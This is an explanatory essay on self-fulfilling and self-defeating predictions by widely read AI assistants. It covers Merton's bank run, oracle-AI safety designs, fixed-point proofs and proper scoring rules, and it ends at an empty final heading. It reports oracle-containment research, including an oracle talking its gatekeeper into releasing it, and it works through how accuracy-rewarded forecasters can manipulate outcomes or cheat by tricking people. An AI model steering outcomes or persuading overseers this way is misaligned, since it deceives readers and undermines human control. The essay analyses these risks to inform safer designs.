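# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating AI predictions when millions read the same answer

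## What a self-fulfilling or self-defeating prediction is, and who was expected to read it

A published prediction can change the event it describes. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because people learned of it and acted on it, and a self-defeating prediction fails for the same reason. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) gave the standard example, an invented bank run in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound and can quickly turn much of its assets into cash, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors come to withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails within two days. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough depositors believe it.

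Without the rumour, the bank in the example would have gone on for years. A prediction's unread outcome is what would have happened if nobody had seen it, and the prediction's effect is the difference between that and the actual outcome. Merton made the same comparison in a footnote on the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because it turns people from the course they would otherwise have taken. Predictions in astronomy have no such effect, since forecasting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

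*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) traces the idea to the logician John Venn, who remarked in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence that conduct. The philosopher Karl Popper later called it the "Oedipus effect". The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) collects this and other names for the idea.

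A self-defeating prediction may be just what its readers need. If engineers read that a dam will probably fail next spring and strengthen it in time, the forecast turns out wrong, but nobody minds. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an AI system to identify future risks want predictions that will negate themselves. Predictions that come true are harder to judge than self-defeating ones like these.

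### Why accuracy is no defence

Merton's definition begins with a false belief. King and Mertens dropped that requirement. On their account a prediction fulfils itself when someone finds it credible enough to use, and the use affects the thing predicted in such a way that the predicted outcome follows. Their main illustration is a school experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. The researchers picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and told the teachers that, according to a test, these children were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later those children had gained more in IQ than the others. (Later reviewers have cautioned against overstating how large such effects are.)

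A self-fulfilling prediction need not be false at first, because a prediction can bring about an outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose a teacher hears that a girl will do well and sets her harder work, and she does well because of it. Had the teacher heard nothing, the girl might have found another source of motivation and done equally well. In that case the outcome would have been the same without the prediction, but the prediction still caused it, just as a careless bonfire can cause a forest fire even if lightning was about to strike. King and Mertens concede that in practice it is often easier to see that a prediction influenced an outcome than to tell whether the outcome would have happened without it.

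Self-fulfilling predictions hide bad forecasters, because people normally discover that a forecaster is bad when the forecasts fail. King and Mertens imagine police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, from software that a bug has made essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the flagged areas. Those officers record more offences there, so after a month the forecasts seem good and the captain has little reason to doubt them. Another captain uses the same forecasts only to share out the hard beats fairly, without changing how many officers patrol each area. The crime figures do not match the forecasts, and this captain starts asking what has gone wrong. A third captain, with the same forecasts, keeps officers away from the flagged areas to spare them stress. Recorded crime falls there, so the forecasts fail and someone again has reason to investigate.

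The same thing can happen even when nobody is careless. Doctors judge that a patient in a coma will have a poor outcome, they withdraw life support, and the patient dies. If the test behind the prognosis was wrong, no later observation will reveal it. A comparison group in which nobody uses the prediction would expose the error, but King and Mertens accept that practical decisions often cannot wait for one.

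Acting on a self-fulfilling prediction can be sensible. In 1932, the depositors who believed the rumour early got their money out. Such a prediction can help each person who acts on it promptly and still leave readers as a group worse off. Checking whether the predictions came true, or whether individual readers were grateful for them, would not reveal this harm.

### Forecasts, advice and rankings

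The prediction in the bank story is a forecast, a statement of what will happen, such as "The bank will probably fail this month." People also ask for advice on what to do and for rankings of their options, and either could also have emptied the Last National Bank. The advice might be "Move your savings," and the ranking might be a list of the town's safest banks with the Last National at the bottom.

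Forecasts, advice and rankings differ in how much they leave the reader to decide. A forecast leaves the response open, and readers may respond in opposite ways. For example, news of a coming shortage makes some people hoard and others do without. Advice specifies what to do. A ranking draws readers towards whatever is at the top, so they tend to make the same choice.

Forecasts are also easier to check than advice or rankings, because a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. Advice and rankings usually rest on an unstated forecast, such as that a road will be quiet or a restaurant will be good, which can itself be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If many drivers follow the same recommendation to take a back road, they can fill it and so defeat the forecast that it would be quiet.

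### The readers that oracle researchers had in mind

Researchers in AI safety ran into the problem while looking for a safe way to use a machine far more intelligent than people. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined what they called an oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. Part of the oracle's appeal was that people could agree on it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, argues that groups with opposed values would each want a different autonomous AI but would all want the same oracle, one that stays confined and answers accurately.

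Self-fulfilling predictions weaken that argument. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post their work, describe a highly trusted oracle that people consult about the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, and prices move as predicted. Both forecasts are fixed points, meaning predictions that are correct once published, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the oracle should give. Choosing between them requires some other criterion, which brings back the dispute about values that an oracle seemed to avoid.

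The arrangements described in these texts imply that an oracle's answers would have few, carefully chosen readers, though none of the texts states this as a premise. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the machine is in a sealed box and exchanges text messages with its keepers, and the baseline precaution is to pick "the least corruptible gatekeeper we can find". A central danger is that the oracle will talk this person into releasing it. The paper cites role-playing trials in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the confined machine and won over the gatekeeper in three of five attempts. The further safeguards depend on a team that controls the whole conversation. The team can restrict the machine to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", reset it after each run, put one question to several isolated oracles and compare the answers, or verify a random sample of answers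 to estimate how far to trust the rest.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) keeps to this arrangement. In its designs, human controllers choose the question, sometimes list the permitted answers, and act on what they read. Its counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so someone must be able to keep an answer from everybody. The paper also recommends questions whose answers do not depend on whether anyone knows them. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. This advice is sensible, but following it requires a recipient who decides what the oracle is asked.

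Armstrong and O'Rourke also noted that a forecast quickly becomes advice. A funder who asks which research project is most likely to succeed, and then funds that project, has nothing to compare the result with. They suggested also funding a second project, picked at random.

The wider public has a small place in this work. One worry in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is that society might come to depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies in a simulation where investors and consumers respond to the forecast. Suppose a company would earn 6 if the network gave no answer. If the network publishes a forecast of 6, the company earns 7.8, so the forecast is wrong even though it matches what the company would have earned without it. Armstrong and O'Rourke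 clearly understood that a public answer can change the outcome it predicts. But their simulation represents the public as a fixed rule that reacts to one published number, and it includes no people who ask the machine their own questions.

### From a gatekeeper to the public

A language model assistant is a public chatbot or AI search tool, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Rubi and Johannes count generative models, which include these assistants, as a type of oracle. The fit is imperfect because an assistant that also sends email or places orders acts on the world directly. But when it answers a question, it affects the world as an oracle does, through the people who read the answer. These assistants now answer more than a billion people.

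At that scale, the most obvious loss is the ability to keep a prediction secret. A team that receives a forecast of a bank failure can warn the regulator and tell nobody else. But someone who asks an AI assistant gets the forecast before anyone has considered whether to release it.

The developer also loses control over the questions, because users ask what they like. An alarming news report may lead thousands of them to ask about the same bank within an hour. The developer can train the assistant to decline certain kinds of question, but has to choose the rule in advance, without knowing who will ask or what will be happening that day.

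A small team can also wait a week before acting on an answer while it looks for other evidence. Any single user of an assistant could do the same, but it is much harder for all the users together, because in a bank run anyone who stops to think ends up at the back of the queue.

The remaining protection was a decision-maker who had to answer for the result. King and Mertens describe how both parties can evade responsibility when one predicts and the other acts. The predictor can say that influencing events was never part of the job, and the party who acted can say they merely expected the outcome and planned for it. Within one team, a common superior can hold both to account. When the forecast came from a public assistant, the company behind it withdrew no money, and each depositor withdrew only their own savings.

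Despite these losses, letting anybody ask an oracle the same question has one real benefit, which is that it reduces the advantage a sole operator would get from private knowledge. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes the warning that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. For example, a sole operator who knew about next month's bank failures could profit at everyone else's expense.

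A forecast can reach a vast number of people without their knowing that others have seen it. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The queue outside Merton's bank came close to being common knowledge, because each depositor could see it and could see the others looking at it. But if a million users read in private chats that the bank is in trouble, each may have no idea whether anyone else has read it. Some will withdraw their money because of the forecast alone. Others would leave it there if they believed they were the only reader, but would withdraw it if they learned how many people had read the same thing.

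## How a forecast's effect grows with the number of people who act on it

A reaction function is the rule f that gives the outcome f(p) when someone publishes the prediction p. The simplest version is a straight line:

f(p) = b + k(p − c)

Here b is the outcome if nobody reads the forecast, and c is what people expected before they saw it. The reaction slope, k, is how much the outcome changes when the published prediction changes by one unit.

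Take a small festival in a region of a million people. Without a forecast, 400 visitors would come (b = 400), although people in the region expect a crowd of only 300 (c = 300). From a forecast of 300 they would learn nothing new, and 400 would still come. A forecast of 400 is news to them, and their response depends on k, which is the product of three factors:

k = share of people reached × share of readers who act × effect if everyone acted

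The last factor is how much attendance would change for each visitor the forecast predicts above expectations, if the whole region read the forecast and acted on it. It is positive if the prospect of a bigger crowd attracts people and negative if it puts them off.

### Finding the forecast that comes true

Suppose twenty people read the forecast, all of them act on it, and the effect if everyone acted would be 1. Then k is 0.00002, and a forecast of 400 changes attendance by two thousandths of a visitor, which is too little to make the forecast wrong. An oracle's keepers would have this little effect if they had no more influence over the festival than anyone else.

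If half the region reads the forecast and acts on it, k = 0.5. A forecast of 400, which is 100 above what people expected, then attracts 50 extra visitors, so 450 come. A forecast of 450 is also too low, because 475 come. Only a forecast of 500 comes true, because it is 200 above what people expected and so adds 100 visitors to the original 400.

If crowds put people off and k = −0.5, a forecast of 400 keeps 50 people at home and 350 come. The correct forecast is then about 367. In both cases the forecast of 400 is self-defeating, since it would have been right if nobody had read it. For any slope other than 1, the fixed point of the straight line is

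p = b + (b − c) × k/(1 − k)

The table applies this formula to audiences of different sizes, with an effect of 1 where crowds attract people and −1 where they repel them.

| People who read and act | Crowds attract: attendance after a forecast of 400 | Crowds attract: correct forecast | Crowds repel: attendance after a forecast of 400 | Crowds repel: correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
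| 10% of the region | 410 | 411 | 390 | 391 |
| 50% | 450 | 500 | 350 | 367 |
| 80% | 480 | 800 | 320 | 356 |

The error in a forecast of 400 grows in proportion to the audience. Where crowds attract people, the correct forecast rises faster and faster as the audience grows, and at an audience of 80% it is double the 400 who would have come if nobody had read a forecast. Where crowds repel people, the correct forecast stays between that 400 and the 300 that people expected, however large the audience becomes. A forecaster who ignores the reaction is therefore much further from the correct forecast where crowds attract people.

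*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967), a RAND Corporation paper, derives the factor k/(1 − k) in another way. In its example, a president announces that the stock market will fall sharply. A share x of investors believe this and sell. The same share of those investors also expect the selling to push prices down and sell for that reason too, and so on through further rounds. If every round matters as much as the first, the total effect is x + x² + x³ + …, which equals x/(1 − x). Raising x from 10% to 90% then multiplies the effect by 81. If each round matters only half as much as the one before, the same increase multiplies it by about 16.

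Rochberg admitted that the model is crude, partly because nobody can sell the same stock twice. But it gives a reason to doubt that effects observed with a small audience will grow in proportion to the audience's size. The later rounds hardly matter when few people heed a forecast, but they may account for most of the effect when many do. Researchers can learn little about those rounds from experiments with a few readers.

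### Correcting a forecast after it misses

A forecaster who doesn't know k could try publishing a figure, counting how many people come, and publishing that count the next time. This works when k = 0.5. The forecasts run 400, 450, 475, 487.5, and the distance to 500 halves at each step. When k = −0.5, they run 400, 350, 375, 362.5, alternating above and below 367 as they approach it.

With k = −1.5 the same procedure fails. A forecast of 400 brings 250 people, a forecast of 250 brings 475, and a forecast of 475 brings about 138. The next attendance is about 644, and after that the formula gives a negative number of people, so the straight line no longer applies. A correct forecast still exists, because if the forecaster publishes 340, exactly 340 people come.

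A fixed point is stable if repeatedly correcting a nearby forecast leads back to it, and unstable if it leads away. On a straight line, the fixed point is stable when k lies between −1 and 1. This assumes that the public starts each round expecting 300 again, as if it had forgotten the earlier forecasts. Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies predictions which change the data they are judged on. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that its basic model has no memory either. Developers make repeated corrections of this kind when they retrain a model on the outcomes of its own forecasts.

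Smaller corrections can reduce the swings. If the forecaster moves only halfway towards the latest attendance each time, the forecasts at k = −1.5 run 400, 325, 344, 339, and settle on 340. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, found a similar pattern in a model where the public makes the corrections. In that model, everyone does the opposite of what they expect others to do. Behaviour swings back and forth for ever if people fully correct their expectations after each mistake, but the swings die away if they correct only part of the error.

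### The 1954 proofs that a correct forecast exists

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change the economy and so falsify itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how two papers answered this argument in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind.

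Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which does not influence events, from a public one, which may. They showed that if a correct private prediction is possible, a correct public prediction exists too, provided the outcome stays within fixed limits and the reaction is continuous. Continuity means that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome.

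The proof for a single number can be drawn inside a square, with the forecast running from 0% to 100% along the bottom and the outcome from 0% to 100% up the side. Forecast and outcome agree at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If it can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at any such point is correct once published. For forecasts of many quantities at once, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on the more general Brouwer fixed-point theorem.

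Continuity only guarantees that a correct forecast exists if the outcome also has upper and lower limits. If the slope at the festival were exactly 1, attendance would be 100 above every forecast, so no forecast would be right. But if the field held only 1,000 people, a forecast of 1,000 would be correct, because 1,100 people would try to come and only 1,000 could get in.

The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem depended on successive corrections converging, so that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. For example, in the festival with k = −1.5, corrections never reach 340, but a forecast of 340 would still be correct, and a forecaster who knew the reaction function could calculate it and publish it at the first attempt.

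The reaction function is hard to know. As Palacio-Vera notes, the forecaster must know how far people will believe the forecast, and the correct number changes with the degree of belief. Suppose the forecaster expects k to be 0.5 and publishes 500, but only half of the readers act, so k is actually 0.25. Then 450 people come, and the correct forecast would have been about 433. With a larger audience, each error about how readers behave affects more people.

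The 1954 proofs also gave no method for finding the right forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides one that learns from past forecasts and outcomes, without knowing the reaction function beforehand. At best, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many cases. The method is therefore more useful for forecasts about many separate people, such as patients' risks of heart disease, than for forecasts about a single election or bank, where the forecaster may never see a comparable case again.

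### Forecasts that cannot be right

A yes-or-no forecast allows no answer in between, so both available answers can be wrong. Suppose people avoid a festival whenever they hear that it will be crowded and flock to it whenever they hear that it won't. Forecasting a crowd then leaves the field empty, and forecasting no crowd draws one.

Publishing a number instead of a yes or no helps a forecaster be right only if people's response changes gradually as the number changes. Suppose 500 people come after any forecast up to 350, and 200 come after any higher one. Every forecast will be wrong, because turnout drops straight from 500 to 200 and never equals the number published.

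Critics of the 1954 proofs objected to this assumption. Barrow's letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, *In short* (1998), insists that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A person either votes for a candidate or doesn't. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) objects that Simon's argument rests mainly on claims about society, which mathematics cannot establish.

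Both objections are fair but limited. The theorem assumes that people's reaction to a forecast is continuous, which is an empirical question. But whole numbers alone cause little error when the audience is large. If each person has a different limit on crowd size, raising the forecast from 400 to 401 changes only a few people's decisions, and the best forecast misses by a person or two. The problem is worse when a single reader decides the outcome, or when thousands of people share one cut-off. If an assistant advised all its users to stay at home whenever the forecast exceeded 400, their combined response could be as abrupt as one person's.

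In a model of people trading under uncertainty, Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. This can happen even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, so continuity can't be taken for granted even when nothing looks unusual about the people involved.

One way around this is to randomise the forecast. Suppose the field fills whenever the published chance of a full field is below 50%, and stays half empty otherwise. Then no fixed percentage is right. But if a forecaster publishes 49% and 51% equally often, at random, the field will fill at about half of many festivals, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo proved that randomised forecasts can pass a wide range of such statistical checks however abruptly people react, as long as the outcomes stay within limits.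 Forecasts that pass may still be of little use, since in this example the field fills every time the forecast is 49% and never when it is 51%.

### Several correct forecasts at once

Too many correct forecasts can be as much of a problem as too few. In the festival example, if the field holds 1,000 people and a strong attraction to crowds raises k to 1.5, forecasts of 0, 100 and 1,000 are all correct. A forecast of 0 keeps everyone away, and a forecast of 1,000 fills the field. The forecast of 100 is unstable. If the published forecast is 110, 115 people come, and repeated corrections raise it until the field is full. If it is 90, 85 people come, and repeated corrections lower it to 0.

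Bank runs can work in the same way. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a certain bank. Depositors read it and decide whether to withdraw their money. If p is the published chance, the actual chance is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are correct once published. If the AI publishes 50%, the actual chance is about 48%. Publishing 48% lowers it to 45%, publishing 45% lowers it to 41%, and further corrections take it down towards 10%. If the AI starts at 70%, corrections raise the forecast to 72%, 74% and 76%, and continue towards 90%.

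The slope of the curve at each fixed point explains the difference. It is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so small errors shrink with each correction and both points are stable. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so errors grow. A forecast of exactly 60% is accurate, but repeated corrections move a slightly lower forecast toward 10% and a slightly higher one toward 90%, which are very different outcomes for the bank.

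Oesterheld and colleagues note that there can be only one correct forecast if the outcome always moves less than the forecast does, by some fixed margin. Even then, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may prefer to publish something else. When several forecasts would be correct, the newspaper has the same problem as the stock-market oracle, since 90% would prove as accurate as 10%. Perdomo shows that an accurate forecast can also be uninformative, because it can match the resulting outcomes exactly and still explain none of the variation in them. For example, if forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would all come true, 50% is as accurate as the other two but tells readers no more than a coin toss would.

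The number of correct forecasts can also change suddenly as the audience grows. Suppose depositors who haven't seen the newspaper behave as they would after a forecast of 10%, and the overall chance of a run is an average weighted by how many depositors have read it. If 90% of depositors read the forecast, 10% is still the only correct answer. If 97% read it, forecasts of about 71% and 79% also come true. If everyone reads it, those two become 60% and 90%. The exact percentages mean little because they come from an invented function, but they show that the last few readers can raise the number of correct forecasts from one to three, with no warning to someone watching a smaller audience.

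### Powerful readers and unresponsive crowds

So far every reader has had an equal effect on the outcome, which is often unrealistic. Suppose the festival's safety officer is the only person who sees the forecast. The officer has planned for 300 visitors and turns away one person for each forecast visitor above that number. A forecast of 400 then leads to an attendance of 300, and the only correct forecast is 350. The slope is −1, even though only one person in a million sees the forecast.

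Rochberg defines a prediction as public if it reaches anyone who could plausibly change the outcome, even if that is only one person. A forecast that shifts one or two votes in a national election doesn't qualify. Reach is therefore better measured by the readers' share of influence over the outcome than by their number. A minister who can close a border may have more influence than a million newspaper readers, and a fund manager who does much of the trading in a small company's shares may have more than thousands of private investors.

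Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two institutions that can influence the outcomes they predict. A bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A school district predicts that a pupil is unlikely to graduate and provides extra help, which makes graduation more likely. In both cases, a single organisation changes someone's prospects by acting on a prediction. Restricting an oracle's answers to a few trusted people therefore limits the effect only if those people lack the power to change what the oracle predicts, and the people with access to an advanced AI system might well have a lot of that power.

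A mass audience, however, may not act on a forecast. In an experiment on contests where voters know little about the issues, Fleitas (1971, *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections*) found that bare poll results were not enough to make people switch. If half the region reads the festival forecast but only one reader in ten acts on it, k falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and a forecast of 400 brings 405 people. That is still far more than twenty readers could bring, but most organisers would call the forecast correct.

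People also have no reason to react to what they already expect. Rochberg gives the example of two basketball coaches before a game that team A is favoured to win by 8 points. A's coach tells A's players they will win by 15, and B's coach tells B's players they will win by 5. The players know that coaches exaggerate, so they mentally subtract 5 to 10 points. Both teams end up close to what they already expected from the betting odds, and the speeches change little. If B's coach had said nothing, though, the players might have concluded that the coach had lost hope. In the festival example, the published p likewise matters less than what readers infer from it, and readers can also react when a forecast they expected doesn't appear.

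Finally, large numbers of readers may act on a forecast and cancel each other out. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, distinguish voters who move towards the leading party from those who move towards the trailing one. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". In this model, the slope is 1 if everyone is a tracker, −1 if everyone is a hermit, and zero if the two groups are equal in size.

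If everyone in the region read the festival forecast and half of them were trackers, a forecast of 400 would come true, just as it did with twenty readers. But some people who dislike crowds would have stayed at home, and an equal number who enjoy them would have come instead. An organiser who counted only tickets would not notice that the forecast had changed who came.

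## Counterfactual oracles and the incentives of a forecaster scored on accuracy

A forecaster who knows how readers will react can work out which forecasts would come true. Whether the forecaster publishes one of them depends on the reward. People and AI systems are usually rewarded with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe.

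The best-known example is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% therefore expects an average penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying 100%.

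If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the honest forecast of 70% would incur an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that developers already use this rule, with the sign reversed, when they train language models to predict text.

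### Why accuracy can reward steering

These rules guarantee honesty only if the forecast leaves the event alone. If the actual chance is f(p) after someone publishes p, the expected Brier penalty is

(p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

The first part is the forecast's error. The second part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and is largest when the chance is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster that can't influence the event can reduce only the error, by forecasting honestly. One that can influence the event can also make it more predictable, and may accept some error to do so.

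Suppose a festival has a 70% chance of selling out, and people in the region already expect 70%. An honest forecast of 70% then leaves the chance unchanged and is accurate. But if each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance by 0.25 points, a forecast of 80% raises the chance to 72.5%. That forecast is off by 7.5 points, yet its expected squared-error penalty is 0.205, lower than the honest forecast's 0.21.

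The table shows the report with the best expected Brier score at different slopes. If the effect is 1 when everyone acts, the slope is the share of people who read the forecast and act on it.

| Reaction slope | Best-scoring report | Actual chance after that report | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.2% | 70.0% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.25% | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 72.5% | 7.5 |
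| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | 18 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94% | 6 |

The error shrinks again at high slopes because readers' reactions make the exaggerated forecast nearly true. With a slope of 0.8, a forecast of 100% is only 6 points too high, but it raises the chance of a sell-out from 70% to 94%. Someone who checked only accuracy would see the forecasts improve between the last two rows, even though the forecaster's influence on the event doubled.

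When readers act to prevent what a forecast predicts, a forecaster can gain a slightly better score by steering them in a way that makes a disaster more likely. Suppose a dam has a 70% chance of failing when people expect a 70% chance, and the slope is −0.25, so each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the chance of failure by a quarter of a point because warnings prompt repairs. The best-scoring report is then about 67%. Because this report slightly understates the danger, people make slightly fewer repairs, and the chance of failure rises to about 71%.

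### How large the distortion can get

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule removes the problem. For every rule that makes honesty the only best policy for a forecaster without influence, they can construct a reaction function with a single fixed point and a slope always below 1 where some other report scores better than the fixed point.

Such cases are also the norm. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, there is zero probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point between 0% and 100%. Under the Brier score, a very small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the squared error, while the gain in predictability grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration. Some exaggeration therefore improves the expected score unless the reaction function's slope at the fixed point is exactly zero or the fixed point is exactly 50%,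 where a small push in either direction leaves the event almost as uncertain as before. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the best-scoring report is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely.

For yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, the error of the best-scoring report is at most the steepest reaction slope multiplied by the report's distance from 50%, so it never exceeds half the slope. If twenty people in a region of a million read the forecast and act on it, the error is at most a thousandth of a percentage point. If a tenth of the region does, the limit is 5 points, and if half does, it is 25. A larger audience raises the limit, although the actual error may stay well below it, as in the table's last row. A second limit, on the distance between the report and the fixed point, rises even faster as the slope approaches 1.

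Oesterheld and colleagues also measured the errors in simulations. For questions with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them (the rest took too long to compute). They measured error as the Euclidean distance between the five published probabilities and the five actual ones. The mean error was 0.10, the median was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The strength of the reaction correlated only weakly with the size of the error (0.31), and the position of the fixed point mattered more.

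These figures come from invented reaction functions, most of which are probably much steeper than readers' reactions to a typical forecast. They describe how a perfectly informed forecaster would behave if its readers had that much influence, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can help. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but these rules reward accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others. With a slope of 0.5 and a permitted error of one percentage point, their rule makes accuracy near 67% about 65 times as important as accuracy near 50%, so a system trained with it might hardly learn to forecast near 50% at all. The rule also still favours the highest or the lowest fixed point when there are several. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily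 small error for questions with three or more outcomes.

A more promising approach is to change what the forecaster may optimise. If training treats the outcome as given and adjusts only the forecast to match it, it does not reward the forecaster for steering the outcome. Like the repeated corrections to the festival forecast, this process ends at a fixed point if it settles at all. Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as safer because the forecaster is not choosing among futures, though the process can still end at a bad one.

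### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes any reward for steering the outcome. People ask it to predict a measurable quantity, such as a company's profit next year, and a random draw then decides what happens to its answer.

Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores it. The reward is

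R = I × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Because only erased answers can earn anything, the oracle gets its best expected reward by answering E(F | erasure), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Changing o can't change that value, so the reward gives the oracle no reason to manipulate anyone. Erasing every answer would work just as well for this purpose, but then nobody would learn anything from the oracle.

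The automatic system needs a clear outcome to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment without having read the answer. One erasure can cover many questions, since their scores are added together.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle on 26 fictional companies. In their test, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been if nobody had read the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. They trained the network only on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on those forecasts, but not on published ones. For example, if a company would earn 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true, since 70% of 6 is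 4.2, 60% of 10.5 is 6.3, and the two add up to 10.5.

The gap of 1.8 assumes that everyone reacts to the forecast. If the people who read it have only a tenth of the influence over the company, and the others behave as if there were no forecast, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 6.18. With a hundredth of the influence, the profit is 6.018. The correct forecast falls from 10.5 to about 7.29 when readers have half the influence, and to about 6.19 when they have a tenth. The counterfactual answer is therefore also a good forecast of the actual outcome when only a small group without special power reads it, but it may not be when it comes from a public assistant.

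### Four designs on the same problem

One of the design's inventors later compared it with three alternatives in a simulation. In each round, an oracle publishes a number between −5 and 5 and is penalised by the squared difference between that number and the outcome, which depends partly on the published number and partly on chance. Two forecasts, −2 and 4, are fixed points, meaning that the average outcome equals the forecast, but outcomes vary far more around 4. In a tiny range around 2.5, the oracle gets a perfect score by cheating, for instance by hacking the set-up or tricking a person.

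A "deluded" oracle, which ignores its own influence and forecasts the average of past outcomes, did badly. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it settled at 4, with an average penalty of 16. In the other 30.7% it drifted to the lower limit of −5 and stayed there, with a penalty of 9. Its penalties were lower while it was learning than after it had settled.

A low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of permitted answers, did much better. It tried the 11 whole numbers for 1,000 rounds and then repeated whichever had the lowest average penalty. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in the rest, with a penalty of about 1 either way. When the same method could choose from 101 numbers in steps of 0.1, it found the cheating answer of 2.5 and gave it in every remaining round. If 2.5 had been unavailable, it would have chosen −2.5, which leads to an outcome of −3 and so is not a fixed point, as the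 theorems of Oesterheld and colleagues suggest.

The counterfactual oracle learned only from erasures, the tenth of rounds in which its public answer was replaced with 0. Its estimate quickly converged to 1, the average outcome in those rounds. It had no incentive to manipulate the outcome through its answer, because nobody saw that answer in the rounds it learned from. But if people read its answer of 1, the average outcome is 2.

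Retraining a forecaster on live results without accounting for its influence on them can lead to large errors. The deluded oracle had the largest errors of the four, even though it was trained only to match past results.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the low-bandwidth oracle as a safeguard against persuasion. People always read its answer, so it can still fulfil its own predictions. They therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. Suppose the question is which of five beaches will be busiest on Saturday. If one beach would be busiest anyway and the answer draws more people there, the answer is still correct. Asking for the quietest beach is riskier, because the answer may send people there. Whether a question is suitable also depends on how many people will hear the answer, since twenty readers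 would make no difference but twenty thousand might.

### Erasure when a billion people can ask

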